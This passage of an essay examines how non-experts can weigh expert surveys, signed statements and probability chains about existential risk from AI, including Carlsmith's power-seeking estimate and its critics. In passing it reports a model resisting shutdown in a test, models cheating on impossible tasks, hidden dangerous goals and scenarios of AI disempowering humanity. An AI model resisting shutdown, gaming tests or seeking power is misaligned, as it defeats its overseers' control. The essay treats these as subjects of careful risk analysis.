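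AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This refutes the claim that only cranks worry about extinction. The survey does not show how many of these researchers expect AI to have dangerous goals of its own, because some may have been thinking of people who misuse AI.

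In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether discussion would reduce disagreement between AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events over short periods. After the two groups had exchanged arguments for months, the median specialist still gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent.

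### Why a second opinion may add nothing

Even a large majority of experts may be weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses probability theory to show that an expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

Suppose an expert has an 80 per cent chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Her belief is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should raise that to 80 per cent on learning that she believes it. The table shows what happens when the listener learns that a second expert agrees.

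| How the second expert forms her view | Chance that she agrees with the first if the claim is true | Chance that she agrees with the first if the claim is false | Listener's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| She often follows the first, right or wrong | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| She starts from the first expert's view but checks some of the reasoning | 90% | 60% | 86% |
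| She works it out independently and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 94% |

The expert in the second row disagrees with the first fairly often, but her agreement is still not evidence, because she is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right. A thousand more people who formed their views the same way would add no evidence either.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts' opinions are independent unless we know otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same few colleagues. This worry applies to AGI, since many of those who expect disaster have read the same books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and many who dismiss the danger may have picked up their attitude from a well-known sceptic or from colleagues. Zerner was right to consult a friend outside LessWrong,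 though the friend's opinion was only as independent as the sources the friend had read.

The same problem affects published research. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) found that several papers cite the same survey, in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. A reader who sees that date in several of these papers has evidence from only one survey. By the time of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the corresponding date had moved to 2047.

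### What people sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Within two weeks, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". This went further than the signatories, who had said which problems deserve priority but not how likely extinction is or what might cause it. Someone could have signed because she thought a 1 per cent risk of extinction was unacceptable, or because she feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. Anyone who cites the statement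 as expert support for the claim that an AGI would seek power is adding something the signatories did not say.

Fisher and Severini also criticise Guterres for presenting the signatories' view as the uniform judgement of experts. We know who signed, but not how many people declined. A survey has a response rate, which gives readers at least some idea of who is missing.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Its open letter described the danger more specifically, as "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter says only that this might happen, so signing it did not amount to predicting that it will.

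The signatures are unlikely to be independent, because people could see which famous colleagues had signed and organisers tend to approach people they expect to agree. They still have some value as evidence, because some signatories, like the expert in the table who checks some of the reasoning, had probably examined the arguments carefully and would not have signed if they had found them weak. An outsider can't tell how many did. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people take the risk seriously, but the thousandth signature adds much less than the first few.

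### What the experts are qualified to judge

Academic posts, prizes and publications show that other specialists consider a person competent. For a question about AGI, we also need to know what the person is competent at. Field quotes Yampolskiy's point that someone who builds AI isn't necessarily an expert on its dangers, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity.

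Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence". Of the five possible answers, 63 per cent chose one of the two lowest, "never heard of it" or "heard of it", and 21 per cent chose one of the two highest, "know a fair amount" or "know it well". That leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but this is a mistake, since 21 per cent is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

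Far more people expected self-preservation drives than knew much about the best-known argument for them. Some may have known the argument under another name or thought of it themselves. Others may have relied on a general impression, perhaps from films. Their agreement shouldn't count as much support for an argument they hadn't studied.

People who knew the term well were less likely to expect tools without goals (29 per cent, against 41 per cent of the others). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the first few arguments weak may stop reading. Familiarity with the term was also only fairly weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and so accounts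 for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

Knowing the literature doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. The people who know most about astrology are mostly astrologers, and they are wrong about whether it works. Similarly, a safety researcher's familiarity with instrumental convergence doesn't make it true, though a sceptic who has never heard of it is poorly placed to reject it. The most useful opinions may come from people such as Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney, who have studied the argument closely and do not all reach the same conclusion.

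Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge decides these disputes. They trace the disagreement over whether AGI would transform society to three questions that technical experts cannot settle scientifically: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up or level off. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in the 2040s, sees technology as a series of S-shaped curves that together produce exponential growth. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks the overall curve will flatten too. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when it will flatten. An expert on neural networks has no special authority on that question, and a historian or an economist might have more.

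This is a good reason to consult a wider range of people about how much AGI would change the world. It is less relevant to what an AGI would want, because Fisher and Severini set out to explain a different disagreement. They also rely on interpreting what prominent figures have written, which cannot show what causes most researchers to hold their views. Hardly anyone is an expert on every part of the question of an AGI's motives, which includes technical issues, such as which behavior training rewards, and philosophical ones, such as whether knowing what is right motivates an agent to do it.

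Peer review is another credential, but it does not guarantee that a paper about AI catastrophe is well argued. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases for papers on AI and existential risk. At least two of them read each of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they kept, and they found many bold claims with little support. Several papers treated machine consciousness as likely or inevitable. One stated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Almost none considered the money, computer chips and political conditions that any future AI would depend on.

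Their review is a useful warning against citing a claim just because it has passed peer review. But it is a qualitative reading by critics of the field, and they left out most of the books, forum posts and preprints where people have made and criticised the main arguments. Some of their objections also don't address the strongest versions of those arguments. For example, the argument that an AGI would seek power doesn't depend on its being conscious, and a shortage of chips might delay an AGI without changing its goals.

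### What the experts stand to gain

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the reports when non-profit organisations paid for the research, but in only 5 per cent when drug companies paid. This can happen without anyone lying, because people can sincerely reach the conclusion that suits them. An outsider can often find out who pays an expert even if she can't assess the expert's arguments.

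In the debate about AGI, almost everyone has something to gain. Companies that sell AI benefit if customers and regulators think it safe. They may also benefit from talk of its terrifying power, which Bareis and colleagues say helps raise the value of their businesses. Marc Andreessen, an investor with money in AI, has said that company heads who warn of danger want regulations that would keep out competitors. Safety researchers need funders to believe that the danger is real, and critics build careers on attacking the hype. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences have an interest too. Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of who counts as an expert, and Bareis and colleagues complain that the literature neglects fields like theirs.

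These interests favor different sides, so a listener can't use them to decide which side is right. They are more useful for judging individuals, because a statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight than one that serves them. Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, which is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right. He has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and has said he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed".

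Hardwig observes that a speaker's motives matter more to laypeople than to other experts. An expert who suspects a colleague of bias can check the colleague's reasoning, but a layperson may have little besides the bias to judge by. If she can follow the argument, she should focus on assessing it rather than the speaker's motives.

### Whether they have been right before

Goldman thinks experts' past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get about whether to trust them. A layperson can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

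No expert has a record of this kind on AGI, because there has been no AGI to make predictions about. This also affects how far we should trust experts' intuitions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite opinions of expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they jointly concluded that it can be reliable if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with good feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly do not. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right.

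Someone who has trained neural networks for 20 years has had thousands of chances to learn which training runs will fail, so her hunches about the next one deserve a lot of weight. But nobody has had any feedback on what an AGI wants. If she feels strongly that an AGI would be harmless or ruthless, a listener should ask for her reasons.

Experts have an unimpressive record on a related question, how fast AI would improve. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. The wording of the question mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. If experts had firm knowledge of the subject, their answers to two such similar questions should not be nearly 70 years apart.

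The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also underestimated progress. They predicted when an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The specialists typically expected 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, but it happened in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill at predicting world events did not help them do better than the specialists.

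Longer-range forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated growth. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis, who expects growth to level off, fitted an S-curve to early data on internet use and predicted that usage would settle at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure in the United States at around 92 per cent and still rising.

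People who expected rapid progress therefore have a better recent record than those who didn't, and they deserve some extra trust about what AI will soon be able to do. That trust doesn't automatically extend to their claims about what goals AI will have, because someone can accurately predict when a machine will win a mathematics medal without knowing whether it would resist being switched off. Many who predicted rapid progress also expected disaster, so it is easy to credit them for both predictions when only the one about progress has come true.

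One useful way to judge an expert's record, even before we know who was right, is to ask whether the expert's confidence matched the arguments available at the time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks back at some of Yudkowsky's earlier positions. It discusses a fast take-off, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The post argues that it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of this in the early 2000s, because the arguments had significant gaps. When other people later published the case for a slower take-off, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to it.

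The post also discussed Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments. After two commenters pointed out a more favourable way to read him, the author said he would now add caveats to that part or leave it out. A layperson who relies on a list of an expert's mistakes is trusting the judgement of whoever compiled it.

Researchers could build a more relevant record by predicting how new models will behave before testing them. They could forecast, for example, how often a model will cheat on an impossible task, or whether more reinforcement learning will make it more ruthless. Someone whose forecasts were often right would deserve more trust about the motives of the next generation of systems. Their claims about an AGI would still be open to some doubt, because it might differ from all of these systems.

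### What to take on trust

A non-specialist can reasonably trust a claim made by experts if the experts could have found out if they were wrong, and if well-informed people who would have liked to reject the claim accept it anyway. The table applies this rule to some claims about AI.

| Claim | Could the experts have discovered a mistake? | Do informed opponents accept it? | Take it on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
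| GPT-5 stopped resisting shutdown in Palisade's test when the user told it to allow shutdown | Yes, by repeating the test | Mostly; they argue about what it means | Yes |
| The theorem of Turner and colleagues follows from its assumptions | Yes, by checking the proof | Yes; Thorstad disputes what it implies about real agents | Yes |
| AGI will arrive by a particular year | Only partly, from earlier forecasts | No | As a rough guide at most |
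| An AGI would seek power | Not yet | No | No |
| An AGI would be a tool without goals | Not yet | No | No |

The claims in the last two rows may still be true, and a listener may come to believe one after examining the reasons for it. She doesn't have to check everything herself, because most arguments about AGI combine results she can take on trust with steps she can judge. For example, she can trust that the mathematics of power-seeking is correct because its critics accept it, and then ask whether a result about most possible goals tells her much about the goals that training would produce. Experts can help with that question too, but they disagree about the answer, so she needs to hear their reasons.

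## Turning arguments into a degree of confidence

A listener who has worked through the arguments about power and training will probably find some steps convincing and others doubtful. To say how confident she is in the conclusion, she has to combine her doubts into one number, and how she combines them can affect that number as much as the doubts themselves.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

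| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways (over $1 trillion of damage, say) | 65% | 14% |
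| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying down the list gives the last column: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Multiplying is correct provided that each figure is the probability of its premise assuming the earlier premises are true.

The two premises at 40 per cent lower the result most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but that it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. And he saw a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human power.

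He published these figures in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises had changed.

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises come closer than his 5 per cent to answering whether advanced AI would seek power. Together they give 0.40 × 0.65 = 26 per cent, assuming people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so. The figure should be a little higher, since some systems might seek power even if safe ones were easy to build. Someone who hears only "5 per cent" could easily conclude that Carlsmith thinks dangerous power-seeking is far-fetched.

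### What a long chain does to an estimate

Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to this method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50 per cent, so an argument with n steps comes out at about 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, whatever its subject. That is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

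His own figures show how strong the effect is. He estimated a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe using a three-step version of the argument, and 69 per cent when he then put numbers on all six premises. He had not changed his mind in between, and he was watching for this mistake.

One cause is that people don't adjust their estimates of later steps enough for the earlier ones. Suppose an argument has three steps, each of which is 90 per cent likely if alignment is hard and 10 per cent likely if it is easy, and we think hard and easy are equally likely. Each step on its own has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first step is true, alignment is probably hard, so the second step is now 82 per cent likely. If that is true as well, the third is 89 per cent likely. The chance that all three are true is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89,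 or about 36 per cent.

Soares thinks something like this affects Carlsmith's fifth premise. He argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so if the fourth premise came true, the fifth very likely would too. Carlsmith was sympathetic and replied that he had been thinking about revising that probability.

Carlsmith had already warned about this kind of bias in his report, and he checked his result by compressing the argument into three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. The match is only weak reassurance because, as he says, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

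His main reply to Soares is that some claims do require several separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. An argument should be divided into steps whose uncertainties are separate. If one underlying fact would make several steps likely, that fact should be its own premise. In the example above, the first question should have been whether alignment is hard.

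The same dispute came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways in which things could turn out well:

- nobody ever builds artificial superintelligence (10 per cent)
- ordinary training makes it safe enough (70 per cent)
- better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70 per cent)
- people see an AI misbehave and shut the whole enterprise down in time (60 per cent)
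- the AI is unable to defeat humanity (20 per cent)

Each figure is the chance that one hope fails if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. He defended the method by pointing out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that it isn't enough to say that each step assumes the earlier ones. He thinks the blogger adjusted too little at each step and left out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually handing over their power to machines. In his best example, survival is the outcome that requires a long chain of steps. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about the year 2093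 puts the chance of surviving that year at 99 per cent, which sounds modest. If she does the same for every year, her estimates imply a 63 per cent chance of disaster.

Multiplying is therefore not a mistake in itself, and a long chain doesn't always favour optimists. A forecaster can check the answer by grouping the steps differently and seeing whether it changes. Soares recommends also writing a chain for the opposite conclusion. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that we might survive even if not all three conditions hold, and he is surely right. But he admits that a catastrophe could likewise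 happen even if one of his own premises was false.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might escape destruction by AI, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy us. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals would.

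As with Carlsmith's premises, each probability assumes that the earlier hopes have failed. The results vary enormously with the figures people put in.

| View | Science stalls | Research ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Puts most hope in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
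| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues think each of the four stories faces serious difficulties, so they reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They add that someone who gives the first two stories a combined chance of 80 per cent must still be at least 75 per cent confident in the other two to keep the risk under 5 per cent. That is quite a strong commitment for someone who thought she was merely unconvinced by the warnings.

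The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Subtracting the probability of each of his premises from 100 per cent gives the probability of a way to survive, and the chance of catastrophe is still about 5 per cent. But the reader has to judge different claims, and many people give a low probability to any detailed story about the future. If a reader gives 10 per cent to each of Carlsmith's six premises, she gets a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If she gives 10 per cent to each of the four survival stories, she gets a 66 per cent chance. She has the same attitude in both cases, so at least one of these answers reflects how the list was framed more than the risk from AI.

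Both lists are also incomplete. Adding ways to survive that the survival stories omit would lower the estimated risk, and adding routes to disaster that Carlsmith's premises omit would raise it. The two results also concern different events. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years, over which even small yearly risks build up. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power as the disaster, but Cappelen and colleagues exclude from theirs cases in which AI systems rule politically and people keep considerable freedom in their own lives.

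### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any probability that comes out of an argument assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "if". For example, suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does. Our estimate of the risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is seriously flawed.

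The correction also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies that an AGI is 99 per cent likely to seek power. A listener thinks the argument is 70 per cent likely to be sound, and without it she would think the claim 20 per cent likely. Her estimate should be 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.20, which is about 75 per cent. The next table shows the results for other conclusions, with the same 20 per cent fallback.

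| What the argument implies | If she thinks it 70% likely to be sound | If she thinks it 90% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is 99% likely to seek power | 75% | 91% |
| AGI is 5% likely to seek power | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| AGI cannot seek power | 6% | 2% |

With that fallback, she must be at least 94 per cent sure that the argument is sound to reach 95 per cent, even if it is presented as a proof. Someone who wants to put the chance below 1 per cent has to be 95 per cent sure of the argument for safety. Few arguments about AGI justify that much confidence.

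The fallback figure is the hardest to choose. It shouldn't be zero, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also shouldn't rest on the same reasoning as the argument in doubt. A listener who chose 20 per cent because she had heard many people repeat the argument would be counting the argument twice.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating how likely an argument is to be sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. For AGI, the theory might be that capable agents choose consistently and find power useful, and the model might be Carlsmith's six premises. If the theory is 80 per cent likely to be good enough for the purpose, the model 90 per cent likely given the theory, and the calculation 99 per cent likely to be correct, the whole argument is about 71 per cent likely to be sound. Someone can therefore give an argument about a 70 per cent chance of being sound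 while thinking that each part is probably right.

Errors in calculation are more common than people expect. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. *AI Survival Stories* contains two errors. It puts the risk of destruction at 24 to 81 per cent for a pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance, but the lower figure should be 32. It also claims that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. Neither error affects the paper's conclusion. In arguments about AGI, the theory is usually weaker than the calculation, as it was in the coherence argument.

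A second argument for the same conclusion adds confidence if it could be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 70 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 9 per cent. But the comparison with evolution and the count of possible goals both depend on assumptions about what training favours, so a mistake there could undermine both.

### Who went looking for the arguments

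The number of good arguments on each side also depends on how hard people have looked for them. Suppose a listener thinks a claim 20 per cent likely and then hears a plausible argument for it. If people would find such an argument 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, she should raise her estimate to 69 per cent. But if clever people have spent years searching, and would have found an equally plausible one 70 per cent of the time even if the claim were false, she should raise it only to 24 per cent.

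Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and that he was too, since he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk for a living. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways that were hard to correct. He also felt that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, so a reader who lowers the 5 per cent further for the same reasons may be correcting it twice.

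Sceptics are a selected group too. People who think the whole subject is silly seldom write long papers about it, so the published case against the danger may be weaker than it could be.

Selection also affects which objections people look for. A listener who can't check every step can partly correct for this by asking how good she would expect the case to look if the claim were false. Nearly everything written about AGI's motives would look much the same to a layperson whether the claims were true or false, so she has a reason to adjust her initial confidence less than she might after seeing how many papers there are.

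### Whether such figures are any use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but argue that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, spend much time worrying about an alien invasion.

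Their objection applies to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events in anything more complicated than a purely physical system. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of other fires, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Nobody has records of earlier AGIs or laws that predict what one would do. A figure such as 5 per cent can make a guess look like a measurement, especially once people quote it without the reasoning behind it.

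*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written before the essay, contains the best reply. It discusses the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that rough and disputed probabilities are a normal part of managing risk, and that people have to use them when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that leaves AI alone because the numbers are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

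Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, and it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. But some measures, such as a long halt to AI research, have such large downsides that they make sense only if the risk is fairly high, so decision-makers considering them need at least a rough idea of how high it is.

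The reply shows that we have to judge how likely the danger is, but not that we should trust a precise figure. Carlsmith would probably agree. When he assigned low and high probabilities to his six premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He used numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would have made his view even less clear to readers and harder for them to dispute.

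### Reporting the result

A single probability leaves out most of what a listener needs. She can learn more if the speaker gives a range, identifies the step in the argument that matters most, and says what evidence would change their mind.

A range should show how far the answer moves when the speaker changes her inputs within reason. It also helps to say what the middle of the range represents. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, and each is either 10 or 90 per cent likely, but we don't know which. The risk is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent, with equal probability. The average is 25 per cent, although the risk is below 10 per cent in three of the four cases. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues from this sort of uncertainty that averages mislead. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the risk is more likely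 than not to be under 3 per cent. But someone making a decision can't ignore the average, because it includes the unlikely cases in which the danger is very great.

The speaker can find the step that matters most by changing one figure at a time. Carlsmith and Soares both put numbers on the three-step version of the argument, so we can do this by replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's result with only this figure changed |
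|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |

Soares and Carlsmith differ most over whether people could contain dangerous systems after things had started to go wrong. Their disagreement about when the technology will arrive hardly matters. Soares expects governments to waste any warning, as he thinks they did when they failed to end risky research on viruses after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith points to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

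This also shows which evidence would help. If someone now puts strong incentives and the necessary technology at 95 per cent each, Carlsmith's original six-premise result rises only from 5 to 9 per cent. How companies and governments respond to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may be more informative, because it bears on the step on which the two men disagree most.

A person who accepted Carlsmith's 2021 figures could therefore say, "I'd say about 5 per cent by 2070, but I could defend anything from 1 to 40. It depends mostly on whether we could regain control after a serious failure. I'd raise my estimate if governments and companies ignored a few bad accidents, and lower it if they reacted quickly and the fixes still worked on more capable systems."

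## Who has to prove what

Someone who hears the estimate of "about 5 per cent by 2070" might answer, "You haven't proved it." This could mean that the speaker has given too little reason to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, or too little reason to do anything about it. Both objections depend on the evidence, but the second also depends on the downsides of acting and what it might prevent.

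### Anyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim, and it falls on whoever makes the claim. Someone who says that an AGI would seek power has to explain why, and so does someone who says that an AGI would be safe, since both are making claims about machines nobody has built. A listener who says only that neither has convinced her has much less to justify. She takes on the burden of proof if she goes from saying "I'm not convinced that it's dangerous" to saying "it isn't dangerous".

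People on both sides try to avoid the burden of proof by treating their own view as the default. The choice of starting point can also let one side avoid it without anyone noticing. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that most debates assume humanity survives and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues instead start from humanity's destruction and ask what might prevent it. Vredenburgh thinks this helps people sort the ways humanity might be saved, but neither starting point is evidence for either side.

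In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford distinguish arguments from trials. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. People in a discussion often want only to adjust how confident they are, which they can do without crossing any threshold. A debate about AGI therefore doesn't need a side that wins by default. If the arguments are inconclusive, a listener can remain 20 or 50 per cent confident that a claim is true.

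The phrase "there is no evidence" also means little until we know how hard people have looked. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and testers truthfully report that they found no evidence of one. She should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent if their test catches such goals nine times in ten, but only to about 18 per cent if it catches them one time in ten.

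### Why uncertainty is not safety

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises the argument that because nobody knows how AI will turn out, it will be fine. It replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that we should go ahead with it. If a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, the post argues, we would have no idea what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to feel safe.

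A defender of Cowen could say that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has wiped out humanity. The post answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human-like species replaced an earlier one, which it puts loosely at a dozen, all of them bad for the earlier species. Anyone who relies on one of these counts has to argue that AI belongs in the category being counted. It also doesn't help to say that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, because the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did with the random line across a circle.

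The post then makes a similar mistake when it says that we should give a statement a probability of 50 per cent if we are totally uncertain about it. We could be totally uncertain about each of three statements about the year 2100: that AI has wiped out humanity, that people are alive but powerless, and that people are still in charge. They can't all be 50 per cent likely, because no more than one of them can be true. Total uncertainty gives us no more reason to expect disaster than safety.

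Cowen also argues that fire was worth having even though it killed people. This argument is about harms and benefits, so it is relevant to deciding what to do about AI even if it is not evidence of what an AGI would want.

### What courts require before they act

Courts have to act without certainty, and they ask for more evidence when a mistake would be worse. In most civil cases in England and the United States, the person suing only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges avoid turning that into a number, but the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone suggested a way to do it when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when guilt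 is more than ten times as likely as innocence, which means a probability of guilt above about 91 per cent.

A government could reasonably require tests of a new AI model even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a ban. Similarly, the police need much less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a search does the owner less harm than a prison sentence and may turn up the evidence that settles the matter.

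### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution saves p × 1,000 units on average. It is worth taking when p × 1,000 is more than 1, which means p is above 0.1 per cent.

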